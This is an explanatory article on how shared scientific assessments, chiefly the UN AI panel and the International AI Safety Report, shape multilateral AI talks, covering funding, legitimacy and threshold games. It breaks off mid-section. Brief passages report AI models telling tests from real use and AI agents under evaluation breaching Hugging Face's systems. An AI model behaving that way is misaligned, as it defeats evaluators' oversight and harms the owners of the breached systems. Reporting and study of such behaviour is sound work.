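# Shared scientific evidence in multilateral talks on AI governance

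## What shared scientific evidence means in international AI talks

In international talks on artificial intelligence (AI), shared scientific evidence is an account of the research, written by experts for all the participating governments, so that delegates can argue about what to do from the same findings. Two such accounts exist. The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 experts of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel) in February 2026. The panel published its first report that July and is to publish one every year. The older account, the International AI Safety Report, goes back to a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and its second edition came out in February 2026.

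The talks are multilateral, meaning that many states take part together under rules they have all accepted and seek a result that applies to the whole group. A multilateral process is all the meetings, drafts and decisions involved, whether or not the states reach a result. At the UN, the process is open to all 193 member states.

### What an assessment contains

Both reports are scientific assessments. In an assessment, experts review the existing research on a question, judge how strong it is and summarise it for decision-makers, without running experiments of their own. In the panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), states gave it the task of "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Two years earlier, the UK government, which hosted the Bletchley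 summit, had set the same limit in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), which said the new report would summarise the best of what was already known and add no new material.

An assessment therefore cannot be much better than the literature behind it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) shows that people use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but adds that systematic data on the frequency and severity of these harms remain limited. Experts writing an assessment can point out such a gap, but closing it requires new research.

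Neither body tells governments what to do. The UN resolution's term for this is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that the experts describe the facts and the likely effects of the options, and governments choose among them. The wording comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or IPCC (2010), described its goal as information that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Under its governing principles (IPCC 1998), its reports should be neutral on policy, though they may have to deal objectively with matters that bear on particular policies.

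Bengio and his colleagues report, for example, that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. This finding is policy-relevant because any government that means to rely on testing before release needs to know it. It would be prescriptive to conclude that governments should therefore license AI developers, and Bengio and his colleagues make no such recommendation.

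In practice, scientific description and policy advice can be hard to separate. In a short report of September 2026, the UN AI panel raised the possibility that AI safety is becoming a matter of collective security as well as of corporate governance. Strictly read, that is a description, but a delegate who thinks the UN has no business regulating AI will take it as a claim about who ought to be in charge. The IPCC has faced the same difficulty for decades. The scholarly chapter *Policy relevance and neutrality* quotes a 2013 self-description in which the IPCC reasons that governments acknowledge the authority of its science by endorsing its reports, and that its work is therefore policy-neutral. The inference is loose, because governments can endorse a text that leans towards a policy.

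A science-policy interface is the set of rules and bodies through which findings reach governments and governments put questions to scientists. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes its basic problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Science loses its credibility when governments are too involved, but scientists who work in complete isolation produce findings that policymakers cannot use. The established bodies for climate and biodiversity deal with this by dividing the work. Governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries, while experts assess the evidence and write the text.

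### The three bodies

The usual model is the IPCC, which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988. The "panel" in its name consists of 195 governments, which meet in plenary sessions and decide by consensus. Thousands of volunteer scientists, who are separate from the panel, review published papers in three working groups, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to limit climate change. The IPCC says it produces a comprehensive set of reports every five to seven years, and that the current cycle, which began in July 2023, will end with a synthesis report in late 2029. Climate negotiators use the results directly. For instance, the March 2023 synthesis report fed into the "global stocktake", the review of collective progress at the Dubai climate conference later that year. In January 2026 the United States announced that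 it was withdrawing from the IPCC.

The International AI Safety Report has a lighter structure. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it and provided the secretariat. A team of more than 30 people writes the text. An Expert Advisory Panel, with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, comments on the drafts, as do senior researchers, companies and civil-society groups, but the writers have full discretion over the content. The 2026 edition lists China among the nominating countries but not the United States, which had been at Bletchley. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and since 2026 it has covered only the "emerging risks" at the frontier of their capabilities. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts,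 which the 2025 edition had covered, partly to complement the UN's work. They write for policymakers who face what they call the evidence dilemma. Acting early means relying on weak evidence and perhaps entrenching measures that do not work, while waiting for strong evidence may leave society exposed.

The UN AI panel has the widest remit and the widest political backing of the AI bodies. Minkara (2026) describes its 40 members as coming from academia, companies, civil society, government and international organisations. They serve in a personal capacity, so the panel's members, unlike the IPCC's, are the experts themselves. There were more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. The panel must give governments one summary report a year and may add thematic briefs, short reports on a single issue, whenever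 it thinks them necessary. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI but is very broad within the civilian field. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 covers seven domains, among them the economy, human rights, health and education, and child safety. The members' three-year term ends in February 2029, some months before the IPCC is due to finish its present cycle, and the same 40 people should have produced several reports by then. A week after the *Preliminary Report* appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that it leaves open how the panel's independence is understood and secured.

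### Exchanging views and agreeing a text

The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of up to two days. Governments, companies, researchers and civil-society groups exchange views and experience there but do not have to agree to anything. At the end, the two ambassadors who lead the meeting write a co-chairs' summary in their own words, which binds no state.

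Negotiation is different and more laborious. States work through a draft until all of them, or enough to win a vote, can accept its wording. The four-page resolution that created the panel and the Dialogue took seven months to agree, and the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists the stages. Member states first met on 17 January 2025. At the end of February they received an elements paper, which sets out the points a text might contain, and on 19 March a "zero draft", the first full version. They held five readings of that draft by mid-May and three more of a revised version by the end of the month. Three further revisions followed, the last on 17 July. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August by consensus, which means that no state asked for a vote.

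In a deliberation, a minister can cite, dispute or ignore a scientific finding, and the meeting goes on. In a negotiation, a participant may want the text to include the finding or a commitment based on it. That gives every government that could lose out a reason to scrutinize how the experts reached the finding.

The second Dialogue will bring the two activities closer together. Under the founding resolution, its co-chairs must also consult governments to "agree on common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These understandings are to feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement in which states decided to create both the panel and the Dialogue. The result will fall well short of a treaty, but states will have to agree on it, which they don't have to do for a co-chairs' summary.

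### The chronology

The politics changed within a short period. The Bletchley group was small but included the leading AI powers, among them China and the United States. The UN track brought in the remaining countries. An advisory body to the Secretary-General had spent nearly a year identifying gaps in international discussion of AI and recommended a scientific panel. The Compact took up the idea, and the resolution of August 2025 carried it out with no state calling for a vote. That consensus had gone by the time the Assembly appointed the members. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against (Paraguay and the United States), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Attendance at the first Dialogue was nonetheless wide. The United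 Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries and names the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of the Republic of Korea as co-chairs for 2027.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments at the Bletchley Park summit agree to support what becomes the International AI Safety Report |
| 22 September 2024 | UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact |
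| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly adopts the founding resolution for the UN AI panel and the Global Dialogue |
| 12 February 2026 | The Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members |
| 1 July 2026 | The panel publishes its preliminary report |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, Geneva |
| 21 September 2026 | The panel publishes its first thematic brief |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, New York, with the panel's next annual report |
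| From September 2027 | The Assembly reviews the Compact and may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue |

### Credibility, legitimacy and salience

Some assessments change what governments do, while others go unread. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) offers a useful vocabulary for the difference, starting with a simple case of one scientist and one decision-maker. The two need to talk because the scientist may answer a question that the decision-maker does not have. If a second scientist contradicts the first, the decision-maker has to judge whom to believe. If a second decision-maker with other interests joins them, both decision-makers will care about who set the research agenda, whose concerns were heard, and whether the procedure was fair to them.

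Each step brings in one of three qualities. Salience is the relevance of the information to a choice somebody faces, and it includes timing. A farmer needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. Credibility means that the user considers the information scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Legitimacy means that the user considers the process unbiased and procedurally fair. All three are judgements that vary by audience. Most users cannot check the science themselves, so they judge its credibility by who took part and which organisation stands behind the work. A diplomat who has never run an AI evaluation, for example, will probably read the list of authors before the findings.

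Cash and his colleagues argue that an assessment must be at least minimally credible, relevant and legitimate to several audiences at once, and that strength in two of these does not make up for failure in the third. Parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because they had little interest in the questions its experts had chosen. In the IPCC's early years, the organisers prioritised credibility, through peer review and careful vetting, and participants from developing countries began to question the absence of their own scientists and perspectives.

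It is unclear how far the framework applies to AI. The research behind it concerns water management in the United States, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries, and its thresholds have no numerical values. The later journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), rightly claims only that efforts that strengthen the three qualities together are "more likely to be effective". The framework is therefore good for diagnosing what went wrong with an assessment but rather poor for predicting whether the next one will succeed.

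Its most practical lesson is that strengthening one quality can weaken another, as the UN AI panel's first thematic brief shows. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel released its assessment of the incident on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly's High-Level Week. The timing was very good for salience. But the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, describes the text as an "advance unedited version". At the UN, that label mostly means that the organisation's editors have not yet gone over the document, which is less serious than a lack of peer review. A more serious concern, which Oweke raised in June before any brief existed, is that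 thematic briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. A government that dislikes the conclusions can raise this objection without finding an error in them. A longer review would have weakened the objection, but it would also have delayed the brief until after the leaders had gone home.

The qualities are sometimes compatible. When the Assembly appointed the panel, the United Kingdom's representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. Publishing them would let scientists check the panel's method and governments check its fairness, without slowing its work much.

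## Why governments pay for evidence they must share

Once an international assessment is published, the governments that paid for it can't stop other states from using the findings, and one state's use doesn't leave less for the others. Economists call something with these two properties a public good. Public goods tend to be underfunded because each potential funder weighs the full cost against only its own share of the benefit.

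Suppose an assessment costs £1 million and is worth £50,000 to each of the UN's 193 members. The total benefit would be £9.65 million, so the assessment is worth doing, but a state that paid for it alone would lose £950,000. In general, with n states, a benefit b to each and a cost c, the assessment is worthwhile if nb is greater than c, but a state acting alone will pay only if b is greater than c.

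The usual remedy is a common body that spreads the cost. UN Secretary-General António Guterres appeals to this idea on the website of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describing its science as "drawn from every region, and available to every government". In practice, the evidence is less of a public good than the theory assumes. The website has the executive summary of the July 2026 report in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French. A ministry without technical staff will also get less from the same document than one that employs machine-learning researchers. And governments are still tempted to let others pay when the common body needs a budget.

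### What the two assessments cost

The UK has published its main contracts for the International AI Safety Report. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, had a £200,000 contract for the interim and first full editions, according to the award notice (DESNZ and DSIT Group Commercial, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, 2024). For the 2026 edition, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) agreed to pay Mila £720,000 to hire the writers and other staff (DSIT, *International Resource*, 2025). DSIT also gave a translation company a contract worth £62,820 (DSIT, 2025). The three contracts total £982,820, excluding the salaries of the nine people at the UK AI Security Institute whom Bengio and colleagues list in the secretariat, and any unpaid time that reviewers and national nominees gave.

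So one state, the UK, was willing to pay for a global assessment more or less alone. This can happen when a rich country has a large stake in the subject, because its own benefit, b, can exceed the cost, c. Other countries then benefit without paying. The UK did not plan to pay indefinitely. When the first full edition came out in January 2025, DSIT promised to provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". The UK institute was still providing it a year later.

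The UN AI panel has many more nominal sponsors but less certain funding. In the founding resolution, states asked the Secretary-General to arrange its secretariat "within existing resources and mandates", as quoted in CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. In UN budget language, this means no new money from the regular budget, to which all members contribute. The secretariat therefore has to borrow staff from elsewhere in the UN system and look for donors.

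The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) ends with a list of the staff who supported it. Nine rapporteurs came from five UN bodies, including UNESCO, the human rights office and the Department of Peace Operations. Three people from the UN's university helped to edit and draft. Two staff from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which coordinates the secretariat, worked on fundraising and logistics. ODET has "only a handful of posts secured" and relies heavily on voluntary funding, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*.

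In the same report, the secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector, for money and in-kind contributions, but gives no amounts. The negotiators had dealt with disclosure only late in drafting the United Nations text. In the second revision, they invited voluntary contributions from states, companies, banks and foundations without requiring anyone to publish them. In the third, they added that the contributions should be "made public in the interest of full transparency", and the adopted text kept only the words "made public".

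A list of names meets that requirement only if the requirement is read generously. Tucker and colleagues object that readers cannot judge a donor's influence without knowing the amounts, the conditions and the split between cash and in-kind help. They would prefer pooled contributions, so that no government's money is tied to a particular output. They also find it awkward that three high-income governments and a private fund pay for a body that warns about the concentration of AI power in rich countries and firms, though they say explicitly that this is not evidence of capture.

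Spain's government approved €3 million for ODET in May 2025, three months before the General Assembly created the panel, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *The Government establishes in the Valencian Community a United Nations division* (2025). The money pays for a division in Valencia that researches AI standards and risk classification. La Moncloa's *Spain signs agreement with the UN to establish a division* (2025) reports that the division will also support the secretariats of several UN initiatives for two years. These documents do not show how much of the €3 million reached the panel.

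Voluntary funding can stay fragile even for a body with a long record. The IPCC wrote to its member governments in July 2025 asking for larger contributions, cut staff travel where it could and froze a vacant post in its secretariat. This is what one would expect if most members hope that somebody else will pay, but it does not explain why some governments pay anyway.

### Reasons to pay all the same

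Most governments cannot check what AI companies tell them about their products. According to the United Nations report, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, the most capable ones. Companies largely design the safety tests of their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results the companies choose to share. The United States and China also dominate the field. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%, and their institutions produced 94 of that year's 107 notable models.

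Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the choice left to other countries, between proprietary American systems and Chinese open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves. A health ministry choosing between them would want advice from someone who sells neither. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) called for "impartial scientific guidance" to help developing countries foster technological autonomy and design their own policies.

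The panel can meet this need only in part, because it runs no tests. Tucker and colleagues complain that it criticises companies for assessing themselves but relies on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or groups close to them. For a government with no experts of its own, an independent reading of the companies' data is still much better than the companies' own reading, though it cannot replace an inspection.

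A common report can also make bargaining easier. Two delegations may both privately believe that current safeguards are weak, but as long as each can pretend to doubt it, each can demand a concession for admitting it. Once both have accepted the same finding, and each knows that the other has, the pretence no longer works and they can move on to remedies. Formal models show, however, that better information does not always make a deal easier. The European Union relies on this reasoning. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, argued in the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that the political debate on AI is outpacing the empirical one, and that the panel will supply a "factual baseline". Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, said in IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) that technology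 had split people into different realities, and that the report might bring member states back "to the same reality".

However, publishing a finding does not make anyone accept it. The panel's July report carries a disclaimer that nothing in it represents the official view of any government, and no government had to endorse the findings. The United States, the leading AI power, voted against appointing the panel. A delegate who quotes the report in a negotiation can show little more than that the other side has received it.

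A panel also gives states without an AI industry a way to influence which questions experts ask. The United Nations report cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) says that AI governance "cannot be decided by a handful of large economies alone". During the negotiations on the resolution, the Group of 77 and China pressed for "meaningful participation in nomination processes", as the G77 recalled on the day the resolution was adopted in August 2025.

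The 40 members come from 37 countries, among them Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Uganda, and experts from California or Britain alone would probably not have written some passages of the report. One describes how an AI-powered scam in East Africa might run through mobile money platforms in local languages, which safeguards designed elsewhere may not fit. Still, the members have promised not to take instructions from any government, so the Ugandan computer scientist on the panel doesn't represent Uganda. The research available to them also deals mostly with rich, English-speaking places. And a country with an expert on the panel may still be unable to afford to send delegates to the meetings where governments discuss the panel's work. In April 2026 the G77 was asking for travel support so that developing countries could attend the Global Dialogue.

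Some governments pay for influence or prestige. Spain's ministry states this motive openly. It wrote that the €3 million should "move the Spanish model of artificial intelligence to the center of international negotiations", and it presented the Valencia office as part of the region's recovery from the floods of October 2024. It listed the payment alongside other signs of Spain's standing, such as the Spanish ambassador's role at the time in leading the UN negotiations on the panel with his Costa Rican colleague. In April 2026 the panel met in the Spanish parliament. According to La Moncloa's *UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez told the meeting that Spain wanted to help design the architecture of AI governance rather than merely observe.

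Donors can pay for a ceremony and an office, but it is much less clear that they can buy influence over the findings, since 40 people from 37 countries have to agree on the text. The report's findings about unequal access and concentrated computing power give some reason for doubt, because they suit the developing countries, none of which appears among its donors. A sponsor that talks too openly about influence may also make other governments trust the assessment less, which would reduce the value of what it is paying for.

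Finally, a government can commission a study to put off a decision. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration responded to Canadian demands for cuts in acid-rain pollution by calling for more research, and Congress did not require deep cuts until 1990. With AI the motive is harder to identify, because the evidence dilemma gives honest governments a reason to wait as well. The negotiators of the founding resolution dropped a plan for a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which CADE describes as contentious, and settled for "common understandings". Some states may have been trying to delay, but the outcome is also consistent with simple disagreement.

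One way to tell caution from stalling is to ask a government which finding would lead it to act, since a government that is waiting for evidence should be able to name one. Stalling also works less well when the experts report every year. Guterres told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know," at the launch of the July report (United Nations, *Press conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

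### Stated and inferred motives

Governments rarely give all their reasons. The table separates what four supporters of these assessments have said from what an outsider might infer.

| Supporter | Reason given in public | Further motive, inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China | Impartial guidance for countries with little capacity of their own, and a part in shaping AI governance | Scientific backing for requests for finance and technology |
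| European Union | An independent factual baseline for policy | Wider acceptance of rules like its own |
| United Kingdom | A shared understanding of AI that builds trust and helps adoption | A leading role in AI safety after the Bletchley summit |
| UN Secretary-General | Equal footing for all states and common ground between rivals | A central place for the UN, and support for his proposed fund |

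These inferences are not equally strong. The one about the Group of 77 and China is hardly needed, because the bloc has always been open about seeing AI primarily as a development issue. At the Global Dialogue in July 2026, it cited the panel's findings on unequal capacity, then asked for technology transfer, fair access to data and new voluntary financing.

The European Union's motives are harder to infer. Viola told the same meeting that the EU has "substantial practice" in governing AI and is ready to share it, and that he wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. European companies already work under the EU's AI rules, so they would gain if competitors elsewhere faced similar duties. An authoritative account of the risks would help to justify those duties. Viola did not make this argument, and the EU may want a factual baseline for other reasons.

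The UK's public reasons have shifted somewhat. According to the UK government, the governments at Bletchley agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, put trust, adoption and prosperity first. Prestige probably plays a part too, since the secretariat sits in the UK's own AI Security Institute and Narayan recalls in his foreword the "landmark" summit the UK hosted. But prestige is unlikely to be the main reason, because the UK has offered to hand the secretariat over to an international home.

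Guterres speaks about equality more than the others do. He said the panel would let all member states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity, according to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday. He also told reporters that geopolitical tension and technological rivalry made common ground urgent (Jiji Press, *University of Tokyo's Matsuo Recommended for U.N. Panel on AI*, 2026). But he is also an advocate. When the panel handed over its report, he told governments "Do not wait" and drew his own conclusion from it, that they lose influence as AI advances without shared rules.

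*Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence* (Guterres, 2026) both announced the panel's appointment and asked for new money. A little over four months later, the panel's United Nations report named his proposed fund as one kind of financing that might help countries pool resources for developing AI. The wording is mild, and the experts may well have reached that view by themselves, but the report is supposed to be non-prescriptive and it mentions the host's own project favourably. Those who worry about the panel's independence might therefore look at the organisation that houses it as well as at its donors.

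### How experts change what a state wants

In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas questioned the assumption, used in the argument so far, that governments know their interests and pay for evidence that serves them. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members may come from different disciplines and countries, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim to which they apply their knowledge.

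Expert communities gain influence when officials do not understand a problem well enough to tell which policy would serve their country and turn to experts for help. The experts explain the causes, point out links to other issues and estimate the effects of each option. They also tell officials what the country stands to lose, and so partly shape officials' idea of the national interest. Members of the community may then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their view of the problem outlasts the crisis that brought them in. If colleagues in several capitals give similar advice, the governments' views of their own interests move closer together, and cooperation that had looked pointless becomes possible.

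The United Nations report cites American data in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, in occupations exposed to AI. It also cites Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. A labour minister whose advisers know only the American study will see AI as a threat to graduates, while one who has heard only about Denmark may see no reason to act. Both ministers want young people to find work, but they will send their diplomats to Geneva with different instructions.

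The main objection is that governments pick experts who suit them, so the advice changes nothing and only lends authority to decisions they have already made. The UK's conduct gives this objection some support. DSIT calls Bengio's role as chair a "direct Ministerial Appointment". It gave his institute the contract without competition because, it said, the writers had to be accountable to him. Bengio had publicly warned about the dangers of advanced AI before the Bletchley summit, so a government concerned about frontier risks chose a chair who shared its concern. Tucker and colleagues raise a similar point about the UN AI panel. They think its emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research agendas of some of its best-known members.

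A government can choose an expert without choosing what the expert finds. If it is uncertain, it cannot know in advance what the advice will be, and it cannot easily take the advice back once it is public. The British notice also leaves the report's final scope and the selection of writers to the chair. The resulting report was not especially convenient for the UK, which paid for it and has built an institute around testing AI models. The report found that reliable testing before release has become harder.

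Moreover, no single government could choose the UN AI panel. The Secretary-General proposed one list of 40 names, with at most two from any country, and the General Assembly voted on it. Ukraine abstained because the list included a Russian expert, Newsday reports, but he still joined the panel. The reply works better for the UN panel than for the International AI Safety Report, where one government chose the chair. In both cases, it does not address a later kind of selection, in which governments choose among the findings.

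It is also doubtful whether the UN AI panel is an epistemic community in Haas's sense. Its members declare only a broad consensus, and none has to endorse every point. They have deliberately given up a common policy aim, or at least the right to state one. According to IPS, Bengio told reporters that recommendations would politicise the work and "pollute" the panel's ability to provide scientific evidence. If Haas is right about where experts' influence comes from, such a panel should change governments' ideas of their interests less than a tightly knit group of ozone or pollution scientists would.

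The early evidence is thin and mixed. The panel wrote in a heading that the AI divide is "not just about access" but about the capacity to influence how AI develops. Within a week, the G77 told the Global Dialogue that the next divide would increasingly concern "the capacity to shape technology". The bloc may have taken this idea from the panel, but it had been asking for a part in shaping AI governance since at least 2025, and it welcomed the report for confirming concerns that developing countries had "consistently raised".

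A better test would be how the bloc responds to a finding it had not asked for, such as the panel's conclusion that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. The bloc's July statement mentions human oversight and safety in general terms but does not take up this conclusion. The four areas of work it proposes are capacity-building, financing, partnerships and coordination within the UN. Delegations had less than a week to digest the report, so the bloc's statement at the second Dialogue in May 2027 will be more informative.

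## When better evidence makes agreement easier, and when it does not

Talks can fail because governments lack facts, because they don't trust each other to keep a promise, or because they agree on the facts and trust the promises but still disagree about who should pay. A scientific assessment can often supply the missing facts. It can also ease distrust if it lets each government see what the others are doing. It rarely settles a dispute over who should pay, and it sometimes makes the dispute worse.

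Suppose several governments are discussing a rule that AI developers must let outsiders test their most capable models before release. One delegation doubts that the models are dangerous. Another accepts the danger but expects a rival's companies to hide their best model from the testers. A third accepts the danger and trusts its rivals, but its own companies would face the longest delays. All three may say in public that the science is still uncertain, because that is the most respectable objection and they can make it without conceding anything.

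Asking what would change a government's position helps to tell caution from stalling. It also helps a chair find the real obstacle, if the chair asks each delegation in private. The distrustful government will ask about inspections, and no test result will change its position. The government with the delayed companies will ask about exemptions, money or a longer transition. Delegates may answer dishonestly, so their country's record is a useful check. A government that has resisted similar rules on products everyone agrees are dangerous is probably not waiting for data about AI.

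Evidence can make it harder for states to agree on sharing costs by showing who will bear them. Suppose AI-enabled fraud will cost one of two states 40 units, and neither knows which. If both dislike risk, both will sign a pact under which the unaffected state pays the victim 20. But if an assessment identifies the victim before they sign, the other state will refuse, because it would pay 20 and get nothing in return. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1971. The victim may still value the warning because it can prepare.

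### A threshold that nobody can locate

Reducing ignorance a little may achieve nothing. Suppose each of ten states can either give up 10 units through restraint, for example by delaying a risky AI model, or give up nothing. If the total they give up falls short of some threshold, a disaster occurs and each state loses 30 units.

If every state knows that the threshold is 100, each knows that all ten must contribute to avoid the loss. A state that expects the other nine to contribute will do so too, because it would give up 10 units by contributing but lose 30 by refusing. Full contribution is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no state can gain by changing its own choice alone. Universal refusal is also an equilibrium, because a single state's 10 units would be wasted. The states need confidence that the others will contribute, which talks, pledges and a trusted report can help to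 supply.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 50 to 150. Within that range, spending another 10 units raises the chance of avoiding the loss by 10/100, or 0.1. This is worth 0.1 × 30 = 3 to the state that pays, but costs it 10. Below 50, the extra spending is worth nothing. So no state pays, whatever it expects the others to do, and each loses 30.

If all ten had paid, they would have had an even chance of escape. Each would have spent 10 and faced an expected loss of 15, for a total of 25, leaving everyone better off by 5. But each contribution of 10 is worth 30 to the group and only 3 to the state that pays it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices produce a result that nobody wants.

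How far would research have to narrow the range? Keep it centred on 100 and call its width w. If the other nine pay, one state's refusal lowers the total from 100 to 90 and the chance of escape by 10/w. Full contribution holds if

30 × 10/w ≥ 10, which means w ≤ 30.

A state is indifferent when the range is exactly 30 units wide, so the range must be narrower than that before each state gains by paying. (Below a width of 20 the formula changes slightly, because a total of 90 then lies outside the range. A state that refuses to pay gives up an even chance of escape, worth 15, so it still prefers to pay.) Cutting the width from 100 units to 40 would be a considerable scientific achievement, but states would still not gain by paying, because a contribution would be worth 7.5 and cost 10.

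Even when the range is narrower than 30, it is still an equilibrium for every state to refuse to spend. As long as any uncertainty remains, the ten states escape only half the time, because their combined budget reaches only the middle of the range. Where the range lies also matters. If the research showed that the threshold was between 120 and 140, the states would know much more but would have no reason to spend anything.

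The economist Scott Barrett developed the theory behind such games for climate treaties. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) says that under the right conditions "nature herself enforces an agreement". No court or sanction has to punish a state that stops contributing, because that state would suffer the resulting disaster.

### The threshold in the laboratory

Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg then tested the idea on people in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), which separated two kinds of uncertainty. Players who did not know exactly how much they would lose by crossing the threshold cooperated as well as players who did, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know where the threshold was. If this carries over to AI, an assessment that estimates more precisely how close a disaster is will help agreement more than one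 that estimates more precisely how bad it would be.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports a follow-up experiment that tested how much uncertainty groups can face and still cooperate. At the University of Magdeburg, 500 students played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pool, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the pool fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold was 150 chips on average, and the €0.10 chips could fill the pool only to 100, so avoiding the loss required many €1 chips.

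The players practised for five rounds in changing groups. In the real round, they proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding, and then bought their chips. Where the threshold was uncertain, a computerised spinning wheel determined its value afterwards.

An expensive chip costs its buyer a net €0.95, so in theory players should cooperate if the range is narrower than 15/0.95, or 15.8 chips, and fail to cooperate if it is wider. The five versions of the game included ranges both narrower and wider than this.

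| Threshold, in chips | Width of range | Groups that escaped, out of ten | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 for certain, and 6 with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0, though one group cut its risk by 7% | 18% |

The change between a width of 10 and a width of 20 is remarkably sharp for an experiment with human subjects. Negotiators may be more interested in the last column, which shows that similar students making similar promises were much less reliable when the range was wide. In questionnaires afterwards, most players with a narrow range said they had pledged what they meant to give, while most of those with a wide range said they had used proposals and pledges to get others to contribute. Some of the apparent distrust between delegations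 may therefore come from scientific uncertainty, in which case better evidence could reduce both.

Experiments with students can show that this mechanism exists, but not which side of the dividing line AI talks fall on. The players had equal wealth and equal stakes, knew the true range in which the threshold lay, and could afford to buy complete safety. Nobody can give AI negotiators such a range, and it is not clear that there is a single threshold to find. Restraint may also not add up in the same way. In the laboratory, a generous player could make up for one who gave little, but nine careful states cannot make up for a tenth whose company releases a dangerous model.

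It still seems right to warn governments against expecting each improvement in the evidence to bring a matching improvement in cooperation, because cooperation may not change for a long time and then may change a lot at once. A warning can still be useful when it gives a wide range for where a threshold lies. According to the research summary in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, players facing an uncertain threshold cooperate less than those who know its location but more than those who face no threshold.

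### What negotiators do with a forecast

Everyone in the game believes the stated range, but delegates are harder to convince. For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (2017), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 Paris climate conference (COP21). Over half were active negotiators, and eight led their delegations.

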